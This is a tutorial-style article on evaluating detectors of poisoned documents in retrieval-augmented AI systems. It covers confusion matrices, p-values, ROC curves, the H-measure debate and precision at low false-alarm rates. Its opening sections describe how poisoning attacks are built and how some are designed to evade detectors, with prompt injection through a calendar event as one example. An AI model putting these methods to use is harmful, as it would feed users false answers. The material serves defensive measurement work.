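# Evaluating detectors of poisoned documents: ROC curves, thresholds and significance tests

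## What a detector of poisoned documents outputs and how it can err

A detector of poisoned documents is a program that examines a text before a language model uses it and estimates whether an attacker has tampered with the text. It gives each text a numerical score, and a rule converts the score into a decision to keep the text or block it. These detectors protect chatbots and search assistants that look up documents to answer questions. Published findings on how well the detectors work conflict. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) ran 13 attacks against 7 defences and found that the detection-based defences had a negligible effect on most types of attack. In *Ranking Is Not Deciding*, Kumar and Sahaym (2026) say that such filters have reported near-perfect detection on specialised test collections, but they trace much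 of that success to how researchers build the test documents. Judging these claims requires terms for the attack, the two mistakes a detector can make, and the role of chance in a test.

### How document poisoning works

The systems at risk use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A language model on its own can draw only on its training data, so a RAG system adds a database of texts (encyclopedia articles, news, a company's files) and a retriever that searches it. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes two steps. The retriever converts the user's question and every text in the database into lists of numbers called embeddings, and picks the few texts whose embeddings are closest to the question's. The language model then receives the question and those texts, and uses the texts to write its answer. Whoever can insert a text into the database can therefore steer the answer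 without changing the model. An attacker might edit a Wikipedia page or put up a website that the database's owner later collects, and an employee could plant a file in a company's private collection.

Here, a poisoned document is a text that an attacker has written or altered to make a system that reads it misbehave. A clean document is one that no attacker has written or altered.

A poisoned document works only if the retriever selects it for the attacker's target question and the language model gives the attacker's answer after reading it. Zou and colleagues build each document from two pieces of text, one for each condition. For the question "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?", one piece makes the document resemble the question and the other supports the answer "Tim Cook". When they added five such documents per question to a database of 2,681,468 clean texts, the model gave the attacker's answer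 to 97% of the targeted questions.

That figure depends on the other documents. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the attack succeeds only when the poisoned texts outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved. In the benchmark of Zhang, Xin and colleagues, the version of the attack that needs no access to the retriever succeeded on 62% of questions from Natural Questions, a standard question-answering collection, and on 3% after they added many more texts containing the right answers. Other attacks need just one document, such as the text proposed in *Practical Poisoning Attacks*, which describes the true answer as outdated and the false one as current. Some attackers use poisoned documents only to make the system refuse to answer.

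Attackers can also plant text on the open web. Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a blog post that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs. Within 24 hours, ChatGPT and Google were repeating it as fact, he recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. A colleague at another outlet tried to displace him with her own post and failed. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) tested this kind of attack systematically by altering search results before they reached research agents, which are programs that run many web searches and write a report. Adding as few as 13 words to one page's snippet put the attacker's chosen product or business into 38–51% of the reports, among runs in which the search engine returned that page.

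Document poisoning overlaps with prompt injection, in which the attacker's text contains an instruction. For example, an AI agent that reads a user's calendar through a software tool may find an instruction to send money in the description of an event. The typical poisoned document in a RAG database contains no instructions, only a false claim. *RAGSentinel* (2026) also distinguishes planting wrong answers in plausible text from hijacking a model with embedded instructions, though an instruction planted in a retrieved document belongs to both categories. The difference matters a good deal for detection because an instruction addressed to an AI looks out of place in a calendar, while a false sentence about a chief executive looks much like a true one.

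### From document to decision

Kumar and Sahaym describe the usual arrangement as a gate between the retriever and the language model. The gate scores each retrieved document, then passes it, blocks it or refers it to a person. Most evaluations cover only passing and blocking. By convention, a higher score means a more suspicious document. The detector flags, and therefore blocks, any document that scores at or above a set threshold.

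Detectors differ mainly in the signal from which they compute the score. Perplexity measures how improbable the wording is according to a language model, which exposes garbled text. Embedding distance is useful because poisoned documents written for the same question tend to resemble each other. In 896 of 900 cases that *GuardRAG* (2026) examined, they were closer to one another than to the clean documents retrieved with them. Other detectors look for retrieved documents that contradict the rest. Trained classifiers learn from labelled examples of poisoned and clean text. Detectors based on model activations, such as *RevPRAG* (2024), use the numbers computed inside the language model as it produces its answer. *ToxicRAG* (2026) adds defences that trace where a document came from.

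An attacker who knows which signal a detector uses can write documents that avoid it. Poisoned documents form tight clusters partly because many attacks copy the user's question into every one. *CamoDocs* (2026) presents an attack that leaves the question out and spreads the embeddings apart.

A score of 0.7 does not necessarily mean a 70% chance that the document is poisoned. Unless someone has checked the scores against real frequencies, it means only that the detector ranked the document above those with lower scores. Some defences produce no scores. They take the whole set of retrieved documents and return the ones to drop, so there is no threshold to adjust.

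### Ten documents and four outcomes

Suppose a detector scores ten documents, of which four are poisoned and six are clean. The poisoned ones receive 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.40, the clean ones 0.80, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. With the threshold at 0.6 the detector flags everything in the upper part of this list:

| Score | Document | Decision at threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | poisoned | block |
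| 0.90 | poisoned | block |
| 0.80 | clean | block |
| 0.70 | poisoned | block |
| 0.50 | clean | keep |
| 0.40 | poisoned | keep |
| 0.30 | clean | keep |
| 0.20 | clean | keep |
| 0.10 | clean | keep |
| 0.05 | clean | keep |

Every document now falls into one of four groups.

| | Flagged | Kept | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 3 (true positives) | 1 (false negative, or miss) | 4 |
| Clean | 1 (false positive, or false alarm) | 5 (true negatives) | 6 |
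| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 |

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of poisoned documents that the detector flags, here 3/4. The miss rate is one minus the TPR, here 1/4. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean documents that the detector flags, here 1/6. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are poisoned, here 3/4. Precision equals the TPR in this example only because the number of flagged documents happens to equal the number of poisoned ones, four. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 means the detector also flags the clean document that scored 0.50. The TPR stays at 3/4, but precision drops to 3/5 and the FPR doubles to 2/6.

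An evaluation has to include both the TPR and the FPR, because a detector can achieve a perfect score on either one at the expense of the other. For example, a detector that blocks every document catches all the poisoned ones but also blocks all the clean ones. Yet of the 21 published evaluations of RAG defences that Kumar and Sahaym surveyed, 12 omitted the FPR at the threshold the defence uses.

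The harm from each kind of error depends on the system around the detector. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection on the outputs that an agent's tools return. PIGuard, one of the fifteen, gave the harmless confirmation "Password updated." a score of 1.00. On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated office, travel and banking tasks, PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the clean outputs. Since a task can involve several outputs and a single flag stops it, those false alarms would have halted 59.8% of the tasks. In a RAG system, the damage from a false alarm is usually less noticeable, because the language model loses a source but still answers from what remains. *CamoDocs* finds that this loss does the most harm when the answer is in the documents and not already in the model.

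The harm from a miss also depends on the attack. If an attack relies on five poisoned texts outnumbering the correct ones, a detector with a miss rate of 1/4 would let through one or two on average, which may be too few to change the answer. The same detector would let through a quarter of the attempts by an attack that needs only one document. The miss rate therefore differs from the share of users who get a wrong answer, which researchers measure separately as the attack success rate.

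### Prevalence, data sets and seeds

Prevalence is the share of documents in a given set or stream that are poisoned, which is 4/10 in the example. Precision depends heavily on prevalence, but the TPR and the FPR do not change with it as long as the poisoned documents and the clean documents each keep the same characteristics. If the example had sixty clean documents instead of six and the detector still flagged one sixth of them, it would have raised ten false alarms, and precision would have fallen from 3/4 to 3/13.

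Prevalence also depends on where the detector sits in the system. In Kumar and Sahaym's experiments, poisoned texts made up between 1.5% and 2.3% of the database, but between 9% and 75% of the candidates that the retriever returned for the targeted questions, because attackers write poisoned documents to be retrieved. Precision measured at one of these places is therefore a poor guide to precision at the other.

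The ten-document example assumes that the threshold of 0.6 was fixed beforehand. If the evaluator had picked it after looking at the ten scores, the result would make the detector look better than it is, because the threshold would have been fitted to those particular documents. Careful evaluators therefore set the threshold on one group of documents, the calibration set, and then measure the detector on a separate group, the evaluation set. A detector that learns from examples needs a further set for training. For each of their four document collections, Kumar and Sahaym assigned 40 of the 100 target questions to training, 20 to calibration and 40 to evaluation. They divided the material by question so that similar passages written for one question could not end up in more than one set. Liu chose each threshold on the same clean outputs that were used in the measurement, and acknowledges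 that this favours the detectors.

Random choices in the software can also affect the results. An experiment may draw the questions for each set at random, and a classifier's training starts from random values. The seed is the number that fixes these choices in one run. Repeating the run with the same seed should give the same result, while changing the seed changes the random choices. Kumar and Sahaym used five seeds. Similar results across seeds show that the random choices made little difference, but they don't show how the detector would do on new documents if every run used the same test documents.

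### What a confidence interval and a p-value mean

The example detector caught three of four poisoned documents, but four documents are too few to estimate its detection rate precisely. A standard exact calculation gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.19 to 0.99 around the observed 75%, a range that would include the rate of almost any detector. The calculation assumes that the four documents are independent draws from the kind of document the detector will encounter in use.

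The 95% means that if researchers repeatedly computed such intervals in valid applications, 95% of them on average would contain the true value (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016, *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*). It does not mean that this particular interval has a 95% chance of containing it. Readers often think it does, and *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review of empirical studies, reports that a high proportion of respondents still overstate the certainty an interval provides.

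A p-value measures how surprising the data would be if some assumption held, often that there is no effect. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*, which Wasserstein and Lazar (2016) published for the American Statistical Association, defines it more exactly as the probability, under a specified statistical model, that a summary of the data would be equal to or more extreme than the value observed.

With only ten documents, we can compute the p-value by counting. If the detector is worthless, its four flags landed on documents at random. There are 210 ways to choose four documents out of ten. Of these, 24 include exactly three poisoned documents and one includes all four. A worthless detector would therefore do at least this well in 25 of 210 cases, which gives a p-value of about 0.12.

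The p-value of 0.12 was calculated by assuming that the detector is worthless, so it can't be the probability that the detector is worthless. Ten documents are too few to settle whether the detector has value, so a p-value above the customary cut-off of 0.05 doesn't show that it has none. The p-value also doesn't measure how good the detector is. With a hundred documents in the same proportions (30 of 40 poisoned ones caught, 10 of 60 clean ones flagged), the TPR and FPR would be the same, but the p-value would fall below one in a million.

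Greenland and colleagues stress that a p-value tests every assumption behind it at once. If an attacker had written all four poisoned documents from one template for one question, they would behave more like one observation than four, and the count of 210 equally likely choices would no longer apply. The p-value also assumes that the evaluator did not select the analysis by its result. If an evaluator tried twenty thresholds and reported only the one with the smallest p-value, that p-value would have no clear meaning, which is why Wasserstein and Lazar ask researchers to disclose every analysis they ran.

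### Three questions for an evaluation

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) is the usual measure of how well a detector's scores rank poisoned documents above clean ones. It depends only on the order of the scores and involves no threshold.

A detector can rank documents well and still classify them badly at the chosen threshold. Halving all ten scores in the example keeps their order but lowers the highest to 0.475, so a detector with a threshold of 0.6 would miss every poisoned document.

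An evaluation has to check whether good results would recur on other documents and with other seeds, for both the ranking and the decisions. Either could look excellent on ten documents and fail on the next ten.

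## The ROC curve and the area under it

The example detector had one pair of error rates at a threshold of 0.6 and another at 0.45. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows the pairs for every threshold. It plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis, so each threshold contributes one point, called its operating point. The method began with the detection of radar signals and soon spread to psychology and radiology, according to *pROC* (Robin, Turck and colleagues, 2011), which describes a software package for analysing ROC curves.

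### Drawing the curve

To draw the curve, we sort the documents from the highest score to the lowest and start in the bottom left corner of the plot, where the threshold is above every score and the detector flags nothing. We then lower the threshold past one document at a time. Each poisoned document raises the TPR and moves the curve up by one divided by the number of poisoned documents, while each clean document raises the FPR and moves the curve right by one divided by the number of clean documents. For the ten documents in the example, a step up is 1/4 and a step right is 1/6.

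| Threshold lowered to | Document passed | Step | FPR | TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.95 | none | start | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | poisoned | up | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.90 | poisoned | up | 0 | 2/4 |
| 0.80 | clean | right | 1/6 | 2/4 |
| 0.70 | poisoned | up | 1/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.50 | clean | right | 2/6 | 3/4 |
| 0.40 | poisoned | up | 2/6 | 1 |
| 0.30 | clean | right | 3/6 | 1 |
| 0.20 | clean | right | 4/6 | 1 |
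| 0.10 | clean | right | 5/6 | 1 |
| 0.05 | clean | right | 1 | 1 |

A perfect detector's curve goes straight up to the top left corner and then across to the top right. If the scores carried no information, the detector would flag about the same share of poisoned and clean documents at every threshold, and the curve would stay near the diagonal.

Each step to the right adds a column to the area under the curve. The column is 1/6 wide and as high as the TPR at that step. The six heights are 2/4, 3/4, 1, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 5.25, so the detector's AUROC is 5.25 × 1/6 = 0.875. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and the area under the diagonal is 0.5.

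### The area as a count of pairs

Each column belongs to one clean document, and its height is the share of poisoned documents that score above it. The average height is therefore the share of poisoned-clean pairs that the detector ranks correctly. In the example, two poisoned documents score above the clean one at 0.80, three score above the one at 0.50, and all four score above each of the other four. That makes 2 + 3 + 16 = 21 correct pairs out of 24, which is again 0.875. In the three wrong pairs, the poisoned document scores 0.70 against 0.80, 0.40 against 0.80, and 0.40 against 0.50.

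AUROC is therefore the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores above a randomly chosen clean one. The count of 21 is the Mann-Whitney U statistic, and AUROC is U divided by the number of pairs.

With 10,000 documents of each kind there would be 100 million pairs, so software usually works from ranks. It numbers the documents from the lowest score to the highest, adds up the ranks of the poisoned ones, and subtracts m(m + 1)/2, where m is the number of poisoned documents. The poisoned documents in the example have ranks 5, 7, 9 and 10, which add up to 31, and subtracting 10 gives 21.

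A poisoned document and a clean document with the same score count as half a correct pair. If the clean document at 0.80 and the poisoned one at 0.70 had both scored 0.75, one wrong pair would become a tie, U would rise to 21.5, and the AUROC would be 0.896. The threshold would pass both documents together, so the curve would take one diagonal step instead of a step up and a step right. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) gives this rule because tied documents have no natural order.

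The rule for ties matters most for detectors that use only a few distinct scores, such as a language model asked to rate suspicion from 1 to 5. If a detector gives every document the same score, its AUROC should be 0.5. But a program that breaks ties by position in the file would report 1.0 if the file listed the poisoned documents first.

### What the area leaves out

The count of pairs depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score, as in the earlier example, leaves the AUROC at 0.875. Squaring the scores or taking their logarithms also leaves it unchanged.

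Prevalence has no effect either. If every clean document in the example appeared ten times, the curve would take ten steps of 1/60 wherever it now takes one step of 1/6, so its shape would stay the same. Robin and colleagues count this among the curve's advantages, since it makes results from different data sets easier to compare. But it also means the AUROC does not reflect the loss of precision that extra clean documents cause. The area does change, however, if the added documents are easier to recognise as clean. Six blank pages with scores of 0.01 would add 24 easy pairs and raise the AUROC to 45/48, or 0.94.

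An AUROC also doesn't identify a good threshold, or show whether a good one exists for a given use. Consider two other detectors, A and B, which sort the same ten documents differently (P is a poisoned document, C a clean one):

| Detector | Order from highest score to lowest | Share of poisoned caught with no false alarms | FPR needed to catch all poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | P P P C C C P C C C | 3/4 | 3/6 |
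| B | P C P P P C C C C C | 1/4 | 1/6 |

Detectors A and B each rank 21 of the 24 pairs correctly, so both have an AUROC of 0.875, the same as the original detector. An operator who can't tolerate any false alarms would want A, while one who must catch every poisoned document would want B.

The area does not show this difference because it is the average TPR over all values of the FPR, so an FPR of 0.9 counts as much as an FPR of 0.01. In the example, the half of the plot where the FPR exceeds 0.5 contributes 0.5 of the total area of 0.875, although few operators would run a filter that blocks most of their clean documents.

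### Areas below one half

An AUROC below 0.5 means that clean documents tend to score higher than poisoned ones. Reversing the scores turns an area of 0.2 into 0.8, and some statistical software chooses the direction from the data by default. Both practices use the labels of the test documents to decide whether a high score means poisoned or clean, and whoever runs the detector doesn't have those labels.

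*SENTRA* (Plyler, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested several detectors of machine-written text, including Binoculars, which compares how predictable a text is to two related language models. Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.952 on text from GPT-3.5 but 0.147 on text from GPT-J, an older open model, and averaged 0.618 across seven text generators. Reversing its scores for each generator with an AUROC below 0.5 would raise the average to 0.774, but no one could achieve this in practice without knowing beforehand which model had written each text.

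Another detector in the same test, Fast-DetectGPT, shows nearly the opposite pattern, with an area of 0.076 on GPT-3.5 and 0.858 on GPT-J. This suggests that its scores went into the calculation with the wrong sign. Reversing the sign for all generators would be legitimate, but it would lower the area for GPT-J to 0.142.

Detectors of poisoned documents that rely on perplexity face the same problem. Garbled attack text has high perplexity, while a fluent passage written by a language model may have lower perplexity than ordinary web pages. A detector that treats high perplexity as suspicious could have an area well above 0.5 on the first attack and well below 0.5 on the second. Evaluators should decide whether high or low scores count as suspicious before the test, or choose using separate documents, and should report any area below 0.5 without reversing it. If an attacker deliberately wrote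 documents to look less suspicious than clean ones, a low area means the attack succeeded, and the attacker could adapt again after the operator reversed the scores.

### Detectors that answer only yes or no

Some detectors output a verdict without a score. They have a single operating point, and Muschelli (2019), in *ROC and AUC with a Binary Predictor*, warns that the area is potentially misleading for them. The usual calculation joins the point to the bottom left and top right corners with straight lines. The area under those lines is

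(1 + TPR − FPR) / 2.

Counting pairs gives the same result. A flagged poisoned document ranks above an unflagged clean one, and two documents with the same verdict are tied. If the original detector reported only its verdicts at the threshold of 0.6, there would be 3 × 5 = 15 correct pairs. The three flagged poisoned documents would tie with the one flagged clean document, and the missed poisoned document would tie with the five unflagged clean ones, making 8 ties. Each tie counts as half a correct pair, so the area would be (15 + 4)/24, or 0.792.

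The detector's AUROC has dropped from 0.875 to 0.792, although every decision at that threshold is the same. The verdicts alone would give 0.625 at a threshold of 0.95 and 0.833 at 0.40. Robin and colleagues note that computing the area this way consistently underestimates the true area when the curve has few points. Comparing a yes-or-no detector with a scored detector by area therefore usually puts the yes-or-no detector at a disadvantage.

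The verdicts alone don't determine the missing part of the curve. If they came from hidden scores, those scores might order the 8 tied pairs all correctly or all wrongly, so the area could lie anywhere between 15/24 and 23/24. A fairer comparison sets the scored detector's threshold so that both detectors have the same FPR, then compares their TPRs.

An evaluator can sometimes obtain scores by asking a model for its confidence. Plyler and colleagues asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to label each text as human or AI and give a confidence between 0 and 1. They converted a confidence of 0.9 in the label "human" to a score of 0.1 for AI, which allowed them to draw a full curve. This reversal is valid because it depends only on the model's label, not on the true label.

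### Hand's objection

AUROC measures ranking, but researchers also use it to decide which detector's mistakes would do less harm. Hand argues that this use is incoherent because it weights mistakes differently for different detectors.

His argument begins with the cost of each error. Let c be the cost of a miss divided by the combined cost of a miss and a false alarm, so that c is 3/4 if a miss is three times as bad. Writing π for the prevalence, the average loss per document at a given threshold is proportional to

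c × π × (1 − TPR) + (1 − c) × (1 − π) × FPR.

For each value of c, some threshold minimizes this loss. An evaluator who doesn't know c could average these minimum losses over all values of c, giving more weight to the values that seem more likely. Hand proves that, with one particular set of weights, this average equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − AUROC), so a larger area means a smaller average loss.

The objection is that the weights behind AUROC depend on the detector. At the best threshold for a given c, the share of clean documents among those with exactly that score equals c, and the weights depend on how many documents the detector places at each score. But the relative harm of a miss and a false alarm depends on the application, so it cannot change with the choice of detector. Hand compares the procedure to measuring one person in inches and another in centimetres, then deciding who is taller from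 the numbers alone.

Detectors A and B are a small example of the effect. Their curves have dents, and Hand first replaces each dent with a straight line. An operator can reach the points on that line by switching at random between two thresholds. For instance, an operator who flags either A's top three documents or its top seven, with equal probability, gets an average TPR of 7/8 at an average FPR of 1/4, which no single threshold of A achieves. Replacing the dents raises the area under each curve from 0.875 to 0.9375.

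With the dents removed, A's entire loss comes from the case in which a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, and B's comes from the reverse case. The remaining weight falls on extreme cases where one type of error does no harm, and either detector can avoid any loss there by flagging everything or nothing. The equal areas therefore result from assessing the two detectors under opposite assumptions about which error is worse.

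A and B have different lowest total penalties when their errors are weighted the same way. Suppose a miss carries a penalty of 3 and a false alarm a penalty of 1. On the ten documents, A's lowest total is 3, from either one miss or three false alarms, while B's is 1, from one false alarm. If the two penalties are swapped, A's lowest total is 1 and B's is 3.

### The H-measure

Hand's alternative, the H-measure, uses one set of weights for every detector. By default, the weights follow the symmetric Beta(2,2) distribution, which peaks where the two errors are equally serious and falls to zero at the extremes. H is one minus the ratio of the detector's average loss to the loss of a detector with no information, so it runs from 0 for useless scores to 1 for perfect ones.

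With these weights, A and B both have an H of 0.70, because their errors mirror each other. Hand also suggests a Beta(4,2) weighting for applications in which misses are worse. This gives 0.66 for A and 0.78 for B, which is consistent with B's ability to catch all four poisoned documents with only one false alarm.

H and AUROC can disagree on real data too. Hand fitted two simple models to a small set of bank customers to predict which ones would turn out bad. The second model had the larger AUROC (0.591 against 0.567) but the smaller H (0.035 against 0.038). Both models are barely better than chance and the gaps are tiny, so the example shows that the two measures can rank models differently, but not how often this matters.

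The choice of weights is a matter of judgement. Hand calls his default partly arbitrary, and *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance* (Hand and Anagnostopoulos, 2012) proposed another. In their software manual, Anagnostopoulos and Hand recommend the newer default to users who don't know the costs, because it treats the costs in a balanced way even when one class is much rarer than the other. Users still had questions about the weighting and the measure's coherence, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2021) answered in *Notes on the H‐measure of classifier performance*.

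### The reply, and what holds for a security detector

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, accept Hand's mathematics but dispute an assumption behind it. They point out that AUROC is coherent on anyone's account as a measure of ranking, since the probability of ranking a random pair correctly involves no costs. Hand's difficulty arises only if one reads the area as an average of losses and assumes that the operator always picks the best threshold for the costs. They consider that assumption too optimistic, because the operator may not know how to find the best threshold, and the best threshold on the validation data may not be the best on new data.

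They therefore average over thresholds and costs separately. Every value of c is equally likely, and the threshold is the score of a document drawn at random. If the two classes count equally, the expected loss is

(1 − AUROC)/2 + 1/4.

The expected loss falls linearly as AUROC rises, and the rule for choosing costs and thresholds is the same for every detector. Even a perfect ranking has an expected loss of 1/4, because many of the random thresholds are bad.

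For any data set of a fixed size, a higher AUROC means a higher balanced accuracy, averaged over all possible cuts in the sorted list. Balanced accuracy is the average of the TPR and the share of clean documents kept. The original example allows eleven cuts, from flagging nothing to flagging everything. The average balanced accuracy over these cuts is 0.67, and the best cut reaches 0.83.

Flach and colleagues also show that H closely resembles an older measure, the area under the cost curve, which plots a detector's smallest loss against the cost of errors. Unlike the older measure, H depends on prevalence and uses Beta(2,2) weights instead of weighting all cost values equally. They find neither change better justified than the original.

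Their reply answers the charge that AUROC is incoherent, but it describes an operator who sets the threshold at the score of a random document. If poisoned documents are rare, that threshold flags about half of all clean documents on average, and no one would run a filter in front of a language model that way. Hand is therefore still right in practice that detectors with equal areas can lead to very different amounts of damage. AUROC remains useful for finding out whether a signal such as perplexity separates poisoned documents from clean ones at all.

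H assumes the detector uses the best threshold for every cost, which is hard to guarantee when attackers change their methods. It also needs a value for prevalence, which can differ greatly between the database and the documents retrieved from it. A team that knows roughly the cost of each type of error would learn more by computing the loss for those costs at the threshold it intends to use.

The dispute doesn't affect the choice when one detector's curve lies on or above the other's everywhere, because that detector can do at least as well however the operator weighs false alarms against missed poisoned documents. Such cases may be uncommon. Hand cites an earlier comparison of classifiers on ten standard data sets, in which one classifier was best at every point on the curve for only one data set. When the curves cross, the choice depends on how many false alarms the operator can accept,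 so some evaluations report only the area over a limited range of FPRs, or the TPR at one fixed FPR.

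## Measuring detection when false alarms must be rare

When two ROC curves cross, the detector with the larger area can be the wrong choice for an operator who tolerates few false alarms. Suppose the curves of two new detectors, X and Y, consist of straight lines. X's curve runs from the bottom left corner to an FPR of 0.01 and a TPR of 0.60, then on to the top right corner. Y's curve bends at an FPR of 0.10 and a TPR of 0.95. The area under each curve is a triangle plus a trapezium:

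X: ½ × 0.01 × 0.60 + 0.99 × (0.60 + 1)/2 = 0.795

Y: ½ × 0.10 × 0.95 + 0.90 × (0.95 + 1)/2 = 0.925

Y is clearly better by AUROC. But an operator who can block no more than 1% of clean documents would catch 60% of the poisoned ones with X and only 9.5% with Y, because Y's curve is a tenth of the way to its bend at an FPR of 0.01. Given 10,000 clean documents and 100 poisoned ones, both detectors would block 100 clean documents, but X would stop 60 poisoned ones and Y nine or ten. Y would have to block about 630 clean documents to stop 60 poisoned documents.

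The curves cross at an FPR of about 6.6%. Y has the larger area because it is better at every higher FPR, and those values make up 93% of the horizontal axis. Real detectors can behave the same way. For example, a detector of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safety training) may have a high AUROC on a family of attacks but a low TPR at its working threshold.

### TPR at a fixed FPR and the partial area

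The simplest remedy is to choose the highest acceptable FPR and report the TPR there, for example "60% TPR at 1% FPR". The evaluator lowers the threshold as far as possible while keeping the FPR within that limit, then counts the poisoned documents that score at or above the threshold. This needs many clean documents, since with only six, a single false alarm means an FPR of 17%. The result describes one point on the ROC curve for the test documents, and a threshold fixed in advance may produce a different FPR on new documents.

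An evaluation has to state its FPR limit as an exact number. *Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that reads the internal activations of the model that re-ranks retrieved documents. The abstract reports a TPR above 85% for detecting poisoned sets of documents "at very low FPR", but doesn't give the FPR. If one set in a thousand were poisoned and the TPR were exactly 85%, about 8% of flagged sets would be poisoned at an FPR of 1%, compared with about 89% at an FPR of 0.01%.

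A single point on the curve can also shift when a few documents change places. The partial area is steadier because it covers the whole curve from an FPR of zero up to a limit e. Its raw value is hard to read, since even a perfect detector gets only e. McClish's standardisation, from 1989, rescales the partial area P so that a worthless detector gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1:

½ × [1 + (P − e²/2) / (e − e²/2)]

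Here e²/2 is the area under the diagonal up to the limit. For X and a limit of 0.10, P is 0.0586 and the area under the diagonal is 0.005, so the standardised value is 0.782. The order of the two detectors depends on the limit:

| Highest FPR included | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.648 | 0.521 |
| 10% | 0.782 | 0.724 |
| 20% | 0.790 | 0.841 |
| 100% (the ordinary AUROC) | 0.795 | 0.925 |

An evaluator who tried several limits on the false-alarm rate could therefore find one that favours either detector, so the limit should be chosen to suit the application before the test. Rivera Soto, Koch and colleagues (2024), in *Few-Shot Detection of Machine-Generated Text Using Style Representations*, used the standardised area under the ROC curve up to a 1% false-alarm rate, partly because their detectors all had nearly perfect full areas and were hard to tell apart by that measure.

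### How low-FPR reporting spread

Much of the current case for reporting results at low FPRs comes from research on membership inference, in which an attacker tries to work out whether a record was in a model's training data. Rezaei and Liu (2020), in *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, complained that published attacks looked successful because researchers didn't report the attacks' high false-alarm rates. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, then argued that the main measure should be the TPR at a low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%.

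Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random about everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously breaches anyone's privacy, even though its AUROC would be barely above one half.

They found a similar problem in a real attack, which treats a record as a training example if the model's error on it is small. The attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced test, but it did no better than chance at every FPR below 20% and identified no training examples at an FPR of 0.1%. One earlier attack with an accuracy of 59.5% failed completely at low FPRs, while another with an accuracy of 53.5% did better there.

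Carlini and colleagues also recommend drawing the whole ROC curve on logarithmic axes. FPRs below 1% occupy only a hundredth of the plot's width on linear axes, whereas on logarithmic axes the range from 0.1% to 1% is as wide as the range from 10% to 100%. They note that many areas of computer security had already designed their methods around low FPRs.

Only part of their argument applies to a filter for poisoned documents. An attacker who identifies even 0.1% of a data set's members with certainty has succeeded, but a filter that catches only 0.1% of poisoned documents is useless, however few false alarms it raises. The filter needs both a low FPR and a high TPR at that FPR.

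### From error rates to precision

How low the FPR must be depends on how rare poisoned documents are. If π is again the prevalence, a share π × TPR of all documents are poisoned and flagged, and a share (1 − π) × FPR are clean and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of both:

precision = π × TPR / [π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR]

Suppose a detector has a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01, and one document in a thousand is poisoned. Among 100,000 documents, it flags 95 of the 100 poisoned ones and 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged documents are poisoned, a precision of 8.7%.

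Catching every poisoned document would raise the precision only to 9.1%. Reducing the FPR helps much more. At an FPR of 0.1%, the precision would be 49%. For a precision of 90%, the detector could flag only about one clean document in 9,500.

Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of judging an alarm by the detector's error rates while ignoring how rare the event is. Axelsson concluded that the false-alarm rate limits the performance of an intrusion detector. In a journal article, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, he added that the required false-alarm rate may be unattainable in some cases.

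*RevPRAG* reports a TPR of 98% and an FPR close to 1% for detecting poisoned RAG answers rather than poisoned documents. By the same calculation, if one answer in a thousand were poisoned, about 9% of the answers the detector flagged would be poisoned.

The prevalence among retrieved documents can be as low as one in a thousand even though Kumar and Sahaym found at least 9% poisoned among the candidates for targeted questions, because most users don't ask those questions. If one question in 90 is a target and the others retrieve nothing poisoned, a prevalence of 9% for the targeted questions becomes 0.1% across all retrieved documents. For the targeted questions alone, at 9%, the detector with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.01 would have a precision of 90%.

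Low precision is most damaging when people have to review the flagged documents. At a precision of 8.7%, they would discard about ten clean documents for every poisoned one they found. If the system drops flagged documents automatically, the FPR is a better guide to the harm. With five clean documents per question and independent errors, an FPR of 1% would remove at least one clean document for 4.9% of questions, which could be acceptable even at that precision.

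### A benchmark with rare attacks and difficult clean text

*PIDS-Bench* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses several of these measures to compare detectors of prompt injection. Its main collection has 35,000 prompts, divided into parts for training, validation and testing, with all paraphrases of one original kept in the same part. Five further sets test particular weaknesses, such as false alarms on harmless text about security and missed attacks with disguised spelling. Shire and Kim trained three of the seven detectors and ran the other four as released. Of those four, two were built for prompt injection and two for unsafe content more broadly.

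The two best detectors were fine-tuned versions of the language models DeBERTa and DistilBERT, with AUROCs of 0.9983 and 0.9974. Shire and Kim report that this order reverses at low FPRs, where DistilBERT has a partial area of 0.937 below 10% FPR and DeBERTa has 0.850.

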